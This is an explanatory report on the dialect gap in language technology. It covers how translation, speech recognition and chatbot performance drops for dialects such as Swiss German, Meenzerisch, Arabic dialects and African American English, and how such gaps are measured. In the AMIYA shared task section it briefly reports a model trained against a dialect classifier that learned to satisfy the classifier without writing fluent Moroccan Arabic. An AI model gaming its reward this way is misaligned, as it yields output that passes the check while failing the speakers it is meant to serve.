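# The dialect gap in language technology: how well tools serve dialect and regional-language speakers, and what those speakers say they want

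## Standard varieties, dialects and how a gap between them is measured

The dialect gap in language technology is the difference between a system's performance in the standard variety of a language and its performance on the same task in a non-standard variety. A translation program may translate Standard German well but Swiss German poorly. A dictation program may transcribe a newsreader's English almost perfectly but make many mistakes with a Glaswegian speaker. Users and researchers had long noted the problem in a few varieties, including Puerto Rican Spanish. *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages* (Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen, 2023) then compared 30 dialects in translation and 33 in speech recognition.

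Language tools learn from text and recordings that are mostly in standard varieties. People who speak other varieties can often switch to the standard, with some effort, or do without the tool. Someone who wants a phone to understand her dialect may not want it to answer in dialect, so speakers' preferences are less obvious than they seem.

### What makes a variety standard

Linguists call any form of a language a "variety" to avoid implying a rank. The standard variety is the form that schools, government and publishing use and enforce. *Versteasch du mi?* (Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi, 2026), a paper on language models and non-standard German and Kurdish, collects the usual marks of a standard from earlier sociolinguists: it holds across regions, people regard it as the best form of the language, and written norms fix it. But the decisive mark is enforcement. Dialects also have norms,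 and their speakers notice when an outsider breaks them, but no institution enforces those norms by, for example, marking down a child's essay. A non-standard variety is any form of a language without such institutional backing, and "dialect" is the everyday word for it.

The boundary between a dialect and a separate language depends on social function as well as grammar and sound. Haugen (1966), in *Dialect, Language, Nation*, distinguished two questions that the terms "dialect" and "language" conflate. The structural question is whether two forms of speech descend from a common ancestor and whether their speakers can understand each other. Even this has no clean answer, because understanding is often partial. The functional question is what people use each form for and how much prestige it carries. Haugen's example was Piedmontese, in north-west Italy, which is structurally distinct from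 both Italian and French and has a long tradition of writing and grammatical study. It is still considered only a dialect because Tuscan became the standard for all Italy.

Haugen describes four steps by which a dialect becomes a standard. A community selects one variety as the norm, codifies it (settles its spelling, grammar and vocabulary), elaborates it for use in law and science as well as at home, and accepts it. Selection is the most plainly political step, because it gives one group prestige and an advantage in competing for position. Nation-building also favours a single variety. The French revolutionaries, for example, passed a resolution condemning the dialects as a remnant of feudal society. These steps do not make the chosen variety better as a language, and Haugen pointed out that every great language of today was undeveloped before going through them.

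*Language, or Dialect, That Is the Question* (Adler, 2021) shows how labelling a variety a language or a dialect can distort counts of its speakers, since a survey question about "languages" may miss people who think of what they speak as a dialect. Catalogues of language data have a similar problem because they sort their holdings by the three-letter codes of an international standard, ISO 639-3. South Tyrolean German, the everyday speech of about 300,000 people in northern Italy, has no code of its own and is grouped under Bavarian. Platzgummer and colleagues note that this makes it hard even to measure how well a language model processes it.

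### Swiss German, Low German and African American English

In German-speaking Switzerland, nearly everyone speaks dialect, and Standard German is mainly for writing. A community's use of two varieties for different purposes is called diglossia. Ferguson (1959) brought the word into English in *Diglossia*, with Swiss German as one of four defining cases. Children learn the dialect at home and the standard at school. People use the standard for sermons, university lectures and newspaper editorials, and the dialect for family conversation. They will read aloud from a newspaper in Standard German, then discuss the article in dialect. Using Standard German in ordinary conversation feels disloyal to the community.

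People in Switzerland also use dialect outside the home. In official figures for 2022, which de Boer reports in *English the fourth most common language in the Swiss workplace, data reveals*, 62.6% said they used dialect at work and 33.6% said they used Standard German. One part of Ferguson's description fits the Swiss rather badly. He wrote that speakers in all four communities regard the standard as superior, but *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues, 2024) describes the Swiss dialects as having high prestige.

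Low German, spoken in northern Germany, is a regional language, meaning a language of one part of a country, sometimes with official recognition. Javanese, in Indonesia, is another. Low German's structure groups it with English, Frisian and Dutch, and it was once an official language. Standard German entered the region in the 16th century as the language of the upper classes and had displaced Low German from most of daily life by the late 20th century. The European Charter for Regional or Minority Languages has covered Low German since January 1999, after its speakers persuaded a reluctant federal government to include it. Despite this recognition, it is not a standard variety. Adler notes that several spelling systems still compete and that none is used across the whole region, which is one reason some linguists still class it as a dialect. Speaker numbers have fallen over the long run,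 though a paper of the Landtag Schleswig-Holstein, the parliament of Germany's northernmost state, mentions a 2016 survey in which the decline had apparently stopped.

African American English (AAE), which researchers also call AAVE or AAL, is a rule-governed variety that many Black Americans speak. Its grammar makes distinctions that standard English does not. For example, "She be working" means that she works regularly, not that she is at work now. AAE has neither the prestige of Swiss German nor the legal recognition of Low German. Haugen observed that Americans stigmatize local dialects less than "bad" English, by which they mean the speech of the lower classes. Speakers of AAE, like speakers of Scottish English, find that speech, dialogue and translation systems do not support the way they talk, and they mask their dialect. Kantharuban and colleagues cite research linking this masking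 to harm to people's mental health and sense of identity.

The same measured gap can mean different things for different speakers. A Swiss user who types a question in Standard German is writing as she always does, but a speaker of African American English (AAE) who changes how he speaks so that a phone will understand him is making another concession to people who think he speaks badly.

### The tools

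Machine translation converts text from one language or variety into another. Researchers often score it with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences the output shares with a human translation. Higher scores are better. Many consumer systems list the major regional dialects of Arabic as separate options, but the translations may be worse than those for standard Arabic.

Speech recognition, also known as speech-to-text or ASR, turns speech into text, as in dictation and automatic subtitles. For dialect, designers must decide whether the program should write down the dialect or its equivalent in the standard variety, a choice that hardly arises with standard speech. One project in South Tyrol chose Standard German subtitles for dialect recordings, which makes the task both transcription and translation.

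Speech synthesis, or text-to-speech, does the reverse and reads text aloud. This is harder for a dialect without a settled spelling, because the same word may be written in several ways. The voice must also speak a particular local variety. Swiss German has no single spoken norm, as Ferguson noted, so a synthetic voice that sounds right in Zurich will sound as if it comes from elsewhere in Bern.

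Chatbots answer typed questions using a language model, a system trained to predict text. They seldom reject dialect outright, which makes their weaknesses harder to see. When Platzgummer asked several of them in South Tyrolean, "Versteasch du mi?" (do you understand me?), they replied that they did. This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how well they understand the dialect.

Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa typically combine several of these components. Speech recognition transcribes what the user says, another component identifies the request, and speech synthesis delivers the reply. A transcription error can therefore make every later step go wrong, even if the other components work well.

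### Dialect input and dialect output

Any of these tools may take dialect as input, produce it as written or spoken output, or do both. An assistant that takes a question in Swiss German and answers in Standard German supports only dialect input. Translating from Low German requires dialect input, and translating into it requires dialect output. Recognising dialect speech requires dialect input, and also dialect output if the transcript is in dialect rather than the standard variety.

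A model trained on the standard variety can often approximate the meaning of text in a related dialect from its resemblance to the standard, but it has no comparable basis for producing the dialect. Kantharuban and colleagues give this as the reason translation quality drops more steeply into dialects than out of them.

Input and output failures also affect users differently. When input fails, the speaker has to repeat herself or change how she talks, whereas a system with faulty output addresses her in a dialect that nobody speaks or in that of a neighbouring area. A person can easily want better dialect input without wanting to risk bad dialect output, and Blaschke and colleagues found that German dialect speakers tended to value input above output.

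### Putting a number on the gap

The usual measure for speech recognition is word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If someone says "move my dentist appointment to Thursday at half past nine", which is ten words, and the program writes "move my tennis appointment to Tuesday at half nine", two words are wrong and one is missing. The word error rate is 3 divided by 10, or 30%. The rate can exceed 100% if a program adds enough words that nobody said.

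The measure counts every word equally. A British reader understands "half nine" as half past nine, so the missing word matters little, while "Tuesday" sends the patient on the wrong day. The measure also depends on having one correct transcript. Where several spellings are in use, as in Low German, a program can recognise every word and still be marked wrong for spellings that differ from the reference. If the reference transcript is in Standard German, a dialect word that the program transcribes faithfully is counted as an error. Part of a dialect's measured error rate can therefore come from the scoring.

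Many text tasks use scores where higher is better, such as the share of correct answers. For these, Faisal, Ahia and colleagues (2024), in *DIALECTBENCH*, a collection of tests for ten text tasks in 281 varieties, define a relative gap:

relative gap = (standard score − dialect score) ÷ standard score

If a system scores 80 in the standard variety and 60 in the dialect, the difference is 20 points and the relative gap is 20 divided by 80, or 25%. Dividing by the standard score matters because the same difference in points can be a small loss or a large one. With scores of 40 and 20, the difference is still 20 points, but the relative gap is 50%.

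The size of the gap depends on the baseline. Faisal and colleagues use either English or the best-resourced variety in each group of related varieties, which is usually the standard. If the system in the example scored 90 in English, the dialect's gap would be 25% against its own standard and 33% against English. The 25% gap reflects only the disadvantage of speaking a dialect, while the 33% gap also includes the disadvantage of not speaking English.

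The formula does not work for error rates, where a higher number is worse. If a recogniser has a word error rate of 10% for the standard and 20% for a dialect, the formula gives minus 100%, which wrongly suggests that the recogniser works better for the dialect. Kantharuban and colleagues therefore use the percentage drop in BLEU for translation but the percentage increase in word error rate for speech.

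The same result can give very different impressions depending on how the gap is calculated. The recogniser just described gets 90% of words right in the standard variety and 80% in the dialect. Its error rate is therefore 10 percentage points higher for the dialect, or twice as high, but its accuracy is only 11% lower in relative terms. A company and its critics could each choose a different one of these figures and report it accurately.

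The choice matters most when somebody asks whether a gap is closing. In this invented case, a recogniser improves for everyone:

| | Standard error rate | Dialect error rate | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 20% | 40% | 20 | 2.0 |
| New version | 5% | 15% | 10 | 3.0 |

The gap has halved in percentage points but grown as a ratio. The dialect speaker now gets fewer errors than before, but three times as many as the standard speaker, up from twice as many.

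Ducceschi and Franzini, in work described by Platzgummer and colleagues, fine-tuned OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper for South Tyrolean dialects, meaning that they trained the existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. The word error rate fell from 56% to 12%, a drop of 44 points that removed nearly four-fifths of the errors. Measuring the remaining gap also requires the error rate on Standard German. If that were 6%, dialect speakers would be only 6 points behind but would still see twice as many mistakes. The safest practice is to report both raw scores so that readers can calculate the ratio themselves.

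### The kinds of evidence

A gap in scores does not by itself show its cause or whether anyone minds it. Researchers have used several methods, each to answer a different question.

- Text benchmarks run systems on fixed written tasks in many varieties, and show how widespread the gap is and where it is largest.
- Tests on recorded speech show how many words a recogniser gets wrong for actual speakers, although two sets of recordings may differ in topic or noise as well as in dialect.
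- Controlled experiments on chatbots use parallel text, the same content written in two varieties, and can show whether the variety alone changes the answer.
- Experiments on causes and repairs alter one thing, such as the training data, and show whether the gap shrinks as a result.
- Reports from users show what a failure costs and how people work around it, but not how often it happens.
- Surveys ask which tools speakers would find useful. Many rely on a convenience sample, meaning respondents who were easy to reach, not a random draw from the population, so their percentages describe the people who answered and may not hold for all speakers.

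## Translation and text tests across varieties

Most of the evidence from text tests concerns translation, one of the few tasks for which researchers have test sentences in many dialects. In a 2023 comparison, Kantharuban and colleagues tested Google's commercial translator, Meta's No Language Left Behind (NLLB), which covers 200 languages, and OpusMT, a smaller academic system from the University of Helsinki. Translating into English, Google's system scored 50.1 BLEU from Standard German, 29.9 from Swiss German (40% lower) and 17.3 from Low German (66% lower). Translating from English, it scored 51.0 into Standard German, 2.9 into Swiss German and 1.8 into Low German. The last two scores are so low because the systems had no setting for such dialects and always produced the standard variety.

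The best system for the standard language was not always the best for the dialect. Translating into English, OpusMT scored ten points below Google on Standard German, but 30.9 to Google's 17.3 on Low German. Kantharuban and colleagues saw a similar pattern in other languages, where translation systems that did better on the standard had steeper drops in score on dialects. The gap also affected varieties with full official backing. European Portuguese is a national standard with its own schools and dictionaries, yet Google scored only 48.1 translating it into English, against 58.0 for Brazilian Portuguese.

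The wealth and number of a dialect's speakers are poor guides to how well translation tools serve them. Kantharuban and colleagues correlated each dialect's translation score, as a share of the best variety's score, with figures for its speakers. (A correlation of 1 means that two things rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no such relation.) The correlations for population, national income and the Human Development Index, a UN measure of health, education and living standards, were all between −0.13 and 0.16. The correlation for income per head was 0.31 for translation out of the dialects and 0.16 for translation into them. In speech recognition, richer dialect groups were, if anything, served worse. These relationships are too weak to predict the gap for a new dialect. Similarity of vocabulary, measured by comparing how the 100 most common words of each variety rank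 in frequency, was a much better guide. Its correlation with translation scores was 0.69 out of the dialects and 0.48 into them.

The finding about wealth deserves less weight than the one about vocabulary. Some of the economic figures exist only for whole countries, so that part of the analysis excludes dialects without a country of their own, such as Kven Finnish. Of the 30 varieties in the translation test, 16 are Arabic, so the analysis mostly compares Arab states. It cannot show whether richer dialect speakers within a country get better tools than poorer ones.

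Extra training data did not always help a system write a dialect. When Kantharuban and colleagues trained OpusMT further on Low German, its translations into English improved, but its translations into Low German stayed poor.

### Distance from the standard

Another test set, *CODET* (Alam, Ahmadi and Anastasopoulos, 2023), shows the effect of distance in much finer steps, with sentences in 891 varieties of twelve languages. Most of the varieties came from dialect atlases, whose fieldworkers had asked people how they would say a given sentence in their own dialect. In one example, Google Translate correctly turned a Standard Italian sentence into "They stole the painting", but when given the same sentence in the variety of Alassio, a town in north-west Italy, it copied the dialect words without translating any of them.

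Alam and colleagues had no human translations for most of these varieties, so they compared the system's translation of each dialect sentence with its translation of the standard equivalent. A system that handled the dialect well would produce much the same English for both. In Italy, scores are highest around Tuscany, whose speech is the basis of Standard Italian, and fall with distance from the region. Swiss German scores are highest in the north, near Germany. In Bengali, the dialect of Jessore, one of the dialects from which the standard developed, scored 0.84 on COMET, a neural measure designed to match human judgments, while the dialect of Barisal scored 0.73. Larger versions of NLLB generally did better, but the differences between dialects remained.

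Scoring a system against itself rewards consistency, which is not the same as being right. Alam and colleagues give the Central Kurdish for "In the elevator, I feel dizzy" as an example. From the standard form, the system produced "I've been spinning around in the mosque". From the dialect of Erbil it produced "I'm in a mosque". If the first translation had served as the yardstick, the second would have earned credit for the mosque. (For Kurdish they did have human translations, so this did not distort the scores.)

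Faisal and colleagues then tested a wider range of tasks in DIALECTBENCH, including translation, classifying sentences by topic, finding names and parsing grammar. It sorts its 281 varieties into 40 clusters, each with its best-resourced variety as the reference. The largest gaps were in the Kurdish and Arabic clusters. When models trained only on English examples classified sentences by topic, the average gap was 12.5%, but the Kurdish gap was 60.6%. The Norwegian gap was slightly below zero because models did a little better on the other varieties than on the reference. In name-finding, Kurdish again had the largest gap, at 78.2% against an average of 22.3%. In grammatical parsing, the Arabic gap was 93.8%, against an average of 26.4%, even when models had training data for each variety.

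These figures are more useful for roughly locating problems than for measuring them. Faisal and colleagues combined existing collections that varied widely in size and quality, and some of the results are clearly artefacts. The average gap for Sorbian in name-finding was −1,163% after training on the reference variety, which is possible only if the reference variety itself scored close to zero. The Kurdish gap in topic classification went from 60.6% to −61.3% when the models were trained on Kurdish instead of English. About three-quarters of the highest-scoring varieties use Latin script, so a variety in another script may score badly for reasons that have little to do with dialect. The systems were also mostly multilingual models from before chatbots.

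### Twelve language models and a dictionary from Mainz

The language models behind chatbots have trained on far more text than those systems, but this may not help much with a small dialect. In *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*, Bui, Mager and colleagues (2026) tested twelve of these models on Meenzerisch, the dialect of Mainz in western Germany and the language of its televised carnival speeches. They scanned a 1966 dialect dictionary, extracted 2,351 words with their Standard German definitions, and used 1,851 of the words in the test. The entries include "Bitzelwasser" (fizzy mineral water), "Rachebutzer" (sour wine) and "Schimmes" (hunger). Of 100 sampled entries, 6 had serious extraction errors.

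In the first experiment, each model received a word labelled as Mainz dialect and had to define it. Llama 3.3 70B, which was also one of the models tested, judged whether each answer matched any of the dictionary's meanings. Average accuracy was 4.24%. Llama 3.3 70B scored highest, at 6.27%, but it judged its own answers. The same models averaged 86.89% on English dictionary words, so they could evidently do the task. The automatic judge seems to have been slightly lenient. When the researchers checked 100 of its verdicts by hand, all 50 rejections were correct, but 4 of the 50 acceptances were wrong.

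The second experiment reversed the task by giving models a Standard German definition and asking for the dialect word. Average accuracy was 0.56%, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, reached 1.51%. The average for English was 58.77%. Only an exact match with the dictionary's spelling counted, so the right word in another spelling scored nothing. Even the dialect's name has two spellings, Meenzerisch and Määnzerisch. Some of the failures may therefore be spelling differences, but probably not most of them.

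Bui and colleagues also tried to raise the scores of Llama 3.3 70B, their best model at definitions. Dialect words often differ from Standard German ones in regular ways, so a few examples might have been enough to reveal the pattern. Ten randomly chosen examples raised accuracy on definitions from 6.27% to 7.67%, a gain that could be due to chance. Fifty examples chosen because their spelling resembled the test word's raised it to 9.24%, a statistically significant gain. They also used another model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate rules for converting dialect into Standard German from the 250 training words. With these rules, Llama reached 8.37%. Neither the examples nor the rules significantly improved Llama's ability to produce dialect words.

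This is strong evidence that the twelve models had hardly learned the vocabulary of Meenzerisch, but weaker evidence about how they would cope with someone speaking it. A dialect dictionary concentrates on words that differ from the standard, whereas an ordinary sentence also contains many words that German speakers from elsewhere would recognise, and the context helps with the rest. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that they tested single words, not sentences. They also note that the dialect has been losing its distinctive words, so people in Mainz today might not know everything in a dictionary from 1966. The comparison is with English, not Standard German, so the difference is not all due to dialect.

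All twelve were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and newer models have since overtaken them, so the 4% figure does not measure what the best current chatbots can do. In Mainz University's press statement *Artificial intelligence struggles to understand the Mainz dialect* (2026), the researchers suggest that the models did badly partly because people mostly speak dialects and seldom write them, which leaves little text to learn from. Newer models may face the same shortage.

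### Arabic dialects in 2026

Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic each have tens of millions of speakers, many of whom write in dialect online. The gap has shrunk a great deal since 2023 for at least some of the larger Arabic dialects. In *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026) tested language models on 16 varieties of Arabic. They had each model translate English sentences twice, first asking only for Arabic and then naming the dialect. The table compares their BLEU scores for GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, with those Kantharuban and colleagues reported for Google.

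| Translating from English into | Google, 2023 | GPT-4.1-mini, asked for "Arabic" | GPT-4.1-mini, asked for the dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic | 22.1 | 16.6 | 16.4 |
| Egyptian | 4.8 | 6.0 | 23.6 |
| Syrian | 3.1 | 4.8 | 20.8 |
| Moroccan | 2.9 | 3.2 | 10.6 |
| Tunisian | 2.1 | 2.6 | 7.6 |

The comparison is loose because the two teams may not have used the same sentences from the AraBench collection, and Jon and colleagues evened out some spelling differences before scoring. When the user asks only for Arabic, the newer model does about as badly on the dialects as Google did in 2023, presumably because it also writes Standard Arabic. Naming the dialect roughly quadruples the Egyptian and Syrian scores. So a large part of the old gap in dialect output came from tools that gave people no way to ask for a dialect. For translation from dialect into English, Jon and colleagues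 found that most of the models could produce high-quality translations.

A BLEU score of 23.6 still looks poor, and scores below 10 usually indicate an unusable translation. Jon and colleagues therefore had people rate 100 of the Egyptian translations from 0 to 100. GPT-4.1-mini averaged 96.3 for accuracy and 96.0 for being in proper Egyptian. Its BLEU score was low mainly because Egyptian has many acceptable ways of writing the same thing, and only one matched the reference. The Moroccan and Tunisian scores may also understate quality, but the raters checked only Egyptian, so those translations may not be as good. Another model, EuroLLM-9B, conveyed the meaning but mostly failed to write Egyptian, scoring 93.0 for accuracy and only 36.4 for dialect.

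Ratings from more countries show the same gap between preserving meaning and writing fluent dialect. For *Alexandria* (El Mekki, Magdy and colleagues, 2026), 55 contributors from 13 Arab countries produced dialect versions of English conversations about topics such as health, farming and banking. The team then tested 24 language models, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Every model they compared with NLLB beat it in every dialect NLLB supports. With its best prompt, Cohere's Command A scored 29.5 into Egyptian against NLLB's 17.2, and 20.0 into Moroccan against 9.8. (These scores use a variant of BLEU that counts pieces of words, so they are not comparable with those in the table.) Native speakers also rated translations by six models. On average they gave more than 3 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but their ratings for fluent dialect fell to about 2 for some models in some countries.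 Mauritanian was the hardest dialect. Raters agreed with one another only moderately, so small differences between models mean little.

Gemini models did best in both directions, but the test may have favoured them. Gemini 2.5 Pro had generated the English conversations, so Gemini translations into English were compared with another Gemini model's phrasing. El Mekki and colleagues found that the models generally did better on sentences that shared more vocabulary with standard Arabic. Kantharuban and colleagues had found a similar pattern for whole dialects. In most of the countries examined, scores fell when speakers mixed in words in Latin script, as people often do when discussing technical subjects.

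Writing a dialect well involves more than translating into it. A competition in March 2026, *AMIYA Shared Task* (Robinson, Abdelmoneim and colleagues, 2026), tested dialect writing more directly. It invited teams to adapt language models to the dialects of Morocco, Egypt, Palestine, Syria and Saudi Arabia. The models had to answer questions in the right dialect, follow instructions and translate between dialect, standard Arabic and English. Six teams entered 45 systems, many based on fairly small open-weight models. An automatic measure called ADI2 scored how well the output matched the requested dialect. Native speakers also rated 100 answers per team in each dialect for fluency (1 to 5) and for whether they did what the user had asked (1 to 3).

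On the automatic measure for Moroccan, the unadapted comparison model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 10.2%, and a team from the National University of Singapore scored 70.1%. But human raters gave the Singapore system 1.43 out of 5 for Moroccan fluency, the lowest score of any team. The team had trained its model by rewarding answers that a dialect classifier recognised as the right dialect, and the model had learned to satisfy the classifier with Moroccan words without producing good sentences. The most successful team overall, from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, scored between 3.20 and 3.59 for fluency across the five dialects. On the organisers' scale, a 3 for fluency means clearly not native Arabic, and a 4 means understandable but probably not native. The team's scores for doing what was asked were between 1.61 and 2.10.

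The translation scores had the opposite flaw. Many of the adapted systems failed to beat the unadapted Llama, even though Llama hardly wrote any dialect. The translation measure counts shared sequences of letters, and standard Arabic shares enough of these with the dialects to score respectably. A developer might conclude that adapting the model had been pointless by looking only at the translation scores, or pick the Singapore system by looking only at ADI2.

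The systems in this competition could not always write a dialect they understood. Robinson and colleagues connect this with their earlier finding that language models tend strongly to produce standard Arabic even when they can understand a dialect. Their raters also noticed that some systems used dialect words correctly in isolation but not as speakers would in conversation.

### Where the test sentences come from

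People speak dialects more than they write them, so researchers use whatever written text they can find. The training material for AMIYA included tweets, Facebook posts, song lyrics and film subtitles. People who post in dialect have already chosen a way to spell it, and their posts may not resemble the speech of neighbours who never write it. Travel phrases, another common source, are short and predictable, so a system may translate them well but still struggle with a conversation about a medical bill.

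Some sentences labelled as dialect in these collections are actually in the standard language. Robinson and colleagues found many standard Arabic sentences labelled as dialect in one of their sources and used an automatic filter to remove them. El Mekki and colleagues cite reports that the Moroccan part of FLORES+, a widely used translation test, is essentially standard Arabic. The Omani results in the study by Jon and colleagues may have the same problem. GPT-4.1-mini scored 21.0 on Omani when asked only for Arabic, but 18.6 when asked for Omani, probably because the Omani reference sentences are close to standard Arabic. If so, a system can score well on Omani by producing good standard Arabic.

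Models may also have seen old test sentences in training. Jon and colleagues used a collection published in 2018 and call this possibility a major shortcoming of their work. The organisers of a later competition avoided the problem by keeping their reference translations private. El Mekki, Elmadany and colleagues (2026) report in *AlexandriaX 2026* that the best team scored 33.5 for translation from English into 13 dialects, against 21.2 for the organisers' baseline system. That team's scores ranged from 42.9 for Syrian to 20.2 for Mauritanian. These figures depend on a single reference translation for each sentence, so a valid alternative spelling or a borrowed French word can lower the score. The organisers recommend using several references or human raters in future.

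Human rating is slow, so the competition also tested whether programs could find and classify translation errors in five dialects. About 58% of the errors that people had marked in the training data were sociolinguistic, far more than were errors of meaning, grammar or spelling. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone scored 46.9 out of 100 on this task, and the winning team reached 49.8 by combining it with a smaller model trained on Arabic. These scores are low enough that native speakers will still have to do much of the checking.

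## Speech recognition tests on dialect recordings

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) set the pattern for research that tests speech recognition on dialect recordings. It tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers.

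The interviews came from two collections that linguists had already transcribed. The Black speakers, who used AAE to varying degrees, lived in Washington, DC, in Rochester, New York, and in Princeville, a rural community in North Carolina. The white speakers lived in Sacramento and Humboldt County, California. Koenecke and colleagues cut the interviews into short clips and matched 2,141 clips from Black speakers with the same number from white speakers by age, gender and clip length. Every system did much worse on the Black speakers. Microsoft's system was the best overall, with error rates of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers. Apple's was the worst, with 45% and 23%.

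The averages understate the difference for someone who needs a usable transcript. If a transcript is unusable when more than half of it is wrong, 23% of the Black speakers' clips produced unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers' clips. Black men had the highest error rate, at 41%, followed by Black women at 30%, white men at 21% and white women at 17%.

Dialect seems to explain more of this than race itself. The median error rate in Rochester was 20%, close to the Californian figures of 18% and 15% and well below Washington's 31% and Princeville's 38%. The researchers counted AAE features in 150 of the clips and found about 5 per hundred words in Rochester, 9 in Washington and 19 in Princeville, the same ranking as for error rates. But only 13 of the speakers came from Rochester, so its low error rate may be due to who happened to be interviewed.

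Koenecke and colleagues also looked for the part of the systems that was failing, and their evidence pointed to the acoustic model, which matches sound to units of speech. The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers had used identical short phrases. Vocabulary did not explain the gap, because 98 to 99% of the words that each group used appeared somewhere in the systems' output. The language model, which predicts the next word, apparently did not explain it either. The companies' language models were secret, so the researchers used three public ones as stand-ins. The Black speakers' words were easier for all three to predict on average, although they gave "he a pastor" a much lower probability than "he's a pastor".

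### Later audits and the quality of the recordings

One weakness of this design is that the two groups' recordings came from different collections, and matching speakers by age and gender does not control for differences in microphones or background noise. In *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) examined how far the origin of a recording might account for errors that others had attributed to dialect. They ran OpenAI's Whisper, a newer recogniser, on the collection that had supplied the Black speakers' interviews.

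Chang, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English*, tested four research models trained on large amounts of untranscribed audio. Their clips of African American English (AAE) came from the same collection that Koenecke and colleagues used, but their white speakers were recorded in a sound-attenuated booth. On an automatic measure of audio quality from 1 to 5, the AAE clips scored 2.29 and the others 3.00. Average error rates were 44.3% for AAE and 31.8% for mainstream American English, and some of that gap probably comes from the difference in recording conditions.

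Within the interviews with speakers of African American English (AAE), error rates rose with the number of AAE features in a clip, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.61. In many of the mistakes, the models spelled out the dialect's pronunciation instead of writing the intended word. They transcribed "it's" as "is" 461 times and "that" as "dat" 69 times.

Chang and colleagues also trained a comparison model without the preliminary learning from untranscribed audio. Its error rates were 74.8% for AAE and 65.3% for mainstream English. The four newer models had much lower error rates for both groups, but errors fell more for the white speakers (51%) than for the AAE speakers (41%). The gap between the groups therefore grew, both in percentage points and as a ratio.

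Audits of other varieties of English mostly find similar gaps. Camille Harris and colleagues had speakers of African American English (AAE), Chicano English and Spanglish read aloud from podcasts, and found that transcriptions were least accurate for minority men (Georgia Tech, 2024). *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial systems on speakers from the Pacific Northwest who were African American, white, ChicanX or Yakama, a Native American people. It traced errors to eleven features of pronunciation, including vowel quality. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 44 papers and describes higher error rates for AAE speakers as a consistent finding.

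The effect of gender is less settled. In *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English*, Serditova and Tang (2026) summarise a 2025 study in which Jahan and colleagues tested twenty systems on four collections of English speech. For most of the systems, a speaker's gender did not predict the error rate. Where it did, the error rate was usually higher for men. The same study did find notable differences between African American English (AAE) and mainstream American English.

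### Dialect speech into standard text

An audit of AAE can use ordinary English spelling for its reference transcript. Choosing a reference spelling is harder for German dialects, because many of them have no widely used one. In *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation*, Blaschke, Winkler and colleagues (2025) therefore transcribed every dialect recording twice, once in improvised dialect spelling and once in Standard German.

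The recordings are stories for young children that Bavaria's public broadcaster, Bayerischer Rundfunk, had aired. Nineteen professional speakers read about four hours of stories in the Franconian, Bavarian and Alemannic dialects of the state's seven administrative regions, and another half-hour is in Standard German. The team tested 14 models from three families, Whisper, XLS-R and MMS. All three were originally trained on data that included Standard German but, as far as the team knew, no German dialect. One version of Whisper had since been trained further on Swiss German.

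Every model did worse on dialect than on Standard German. The best, Whisper large-v3, had a word error rate of 31% on the dialect recordings, more than three times its 9% on the Standard German ones. Both rates were measured against Standard German text. The team found no consistent differences between regions, but with only two to four speakers per region, the test was unlikely to reveal any.

To turn dialect speech into standard text, a program has to recognise the words, give them their standard spelling and sometimes rebuild the sentence. In one story, a character from Middle Franconia orders everyone to look for "da Mathilda ihr Geldstück", literally "the Mathilda her coin". The Standard German transcript has "Mathildas Geldstück". Whisper transcribed the phrase as "der Mathilda ihr Geldstück", which has standard spelling but dialect grammar. Germans say this informally, and any of them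 would understand it. Scored against the standard transcript, it has three errors: one wrong word and two extra words.

The character then threatens to show everyone "wo da Bartl an Most hoid" (literally "where Barthel fetches the cider", meaning "what's what"). Whisper kept the idiom but transcribed the name as "Badl". The standard transcript uses a different phrase, so even a perfect transcription of the idiom would have scored badly. That mismatch doesn't explain other errors in the sentence, such as turning "spread out" into "Ausschwärmer", a noun meaning people who swarm.

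The choice of transcript can matter as much as the choice of system. The dialect and standard transcripts of a sentence differ by an average of 57% at the word level, so a program that transcribed the dialect perfectly would have an error rate of about 57% against the standard transcript, much worse than Whisper's. Whisper's output for dialect speech was nearly always closer to Standard German. XLS-R and MMS follow the sounds more literally, and their output was closer to the dialect in letter-by-letter comparisons. Whisper large-v3 still performed best against either transcript.

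Blaschke and colleagues checked Whisper's output by hand for one story from each region, 305 sentences in all, to see how much of the 31% was unfair. The table shows what happened to words, grouped by how the two transcripts differed.

| Difference between dialect and standard | Matched the standard transcript | Valid alternative | Real error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (same word) | 86% | 4% | 10% |
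| Pronunciation or word ending | 75% | 5% | 20% |
| Article before a name | 10% | 77% | 13% |
| Word order | 0% | 82% | 18% |
| Choice of word | 8% | 30% | 63% |

The scoring is unfair to dialect grammar because, where word order differed, most of the errors it counted were acceptable German. But such cases are rare. The first two rows cover about nine words in ten, and in those rows real errors outnumber valid alternatives by more than two to one, so most of the gap must be genuine. Distinctive dialect words caused the most trouble, as they did for the chatbots tested on Mainz vocabulary, but they made up only 2% of the words in these stories.

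Three German speakers also rated Whisper's dialect output, giving it on average 3.9 out of 5 for preserving the meaning and 3.7 for fluency. Their ratings correlated with word error rate at a little under −0.6. The error rate is therefore a usable but rough guide to quality, and "31% wrong" probably makes the transcripts sound worse than these speakers found them.

### Variation inside a dialect

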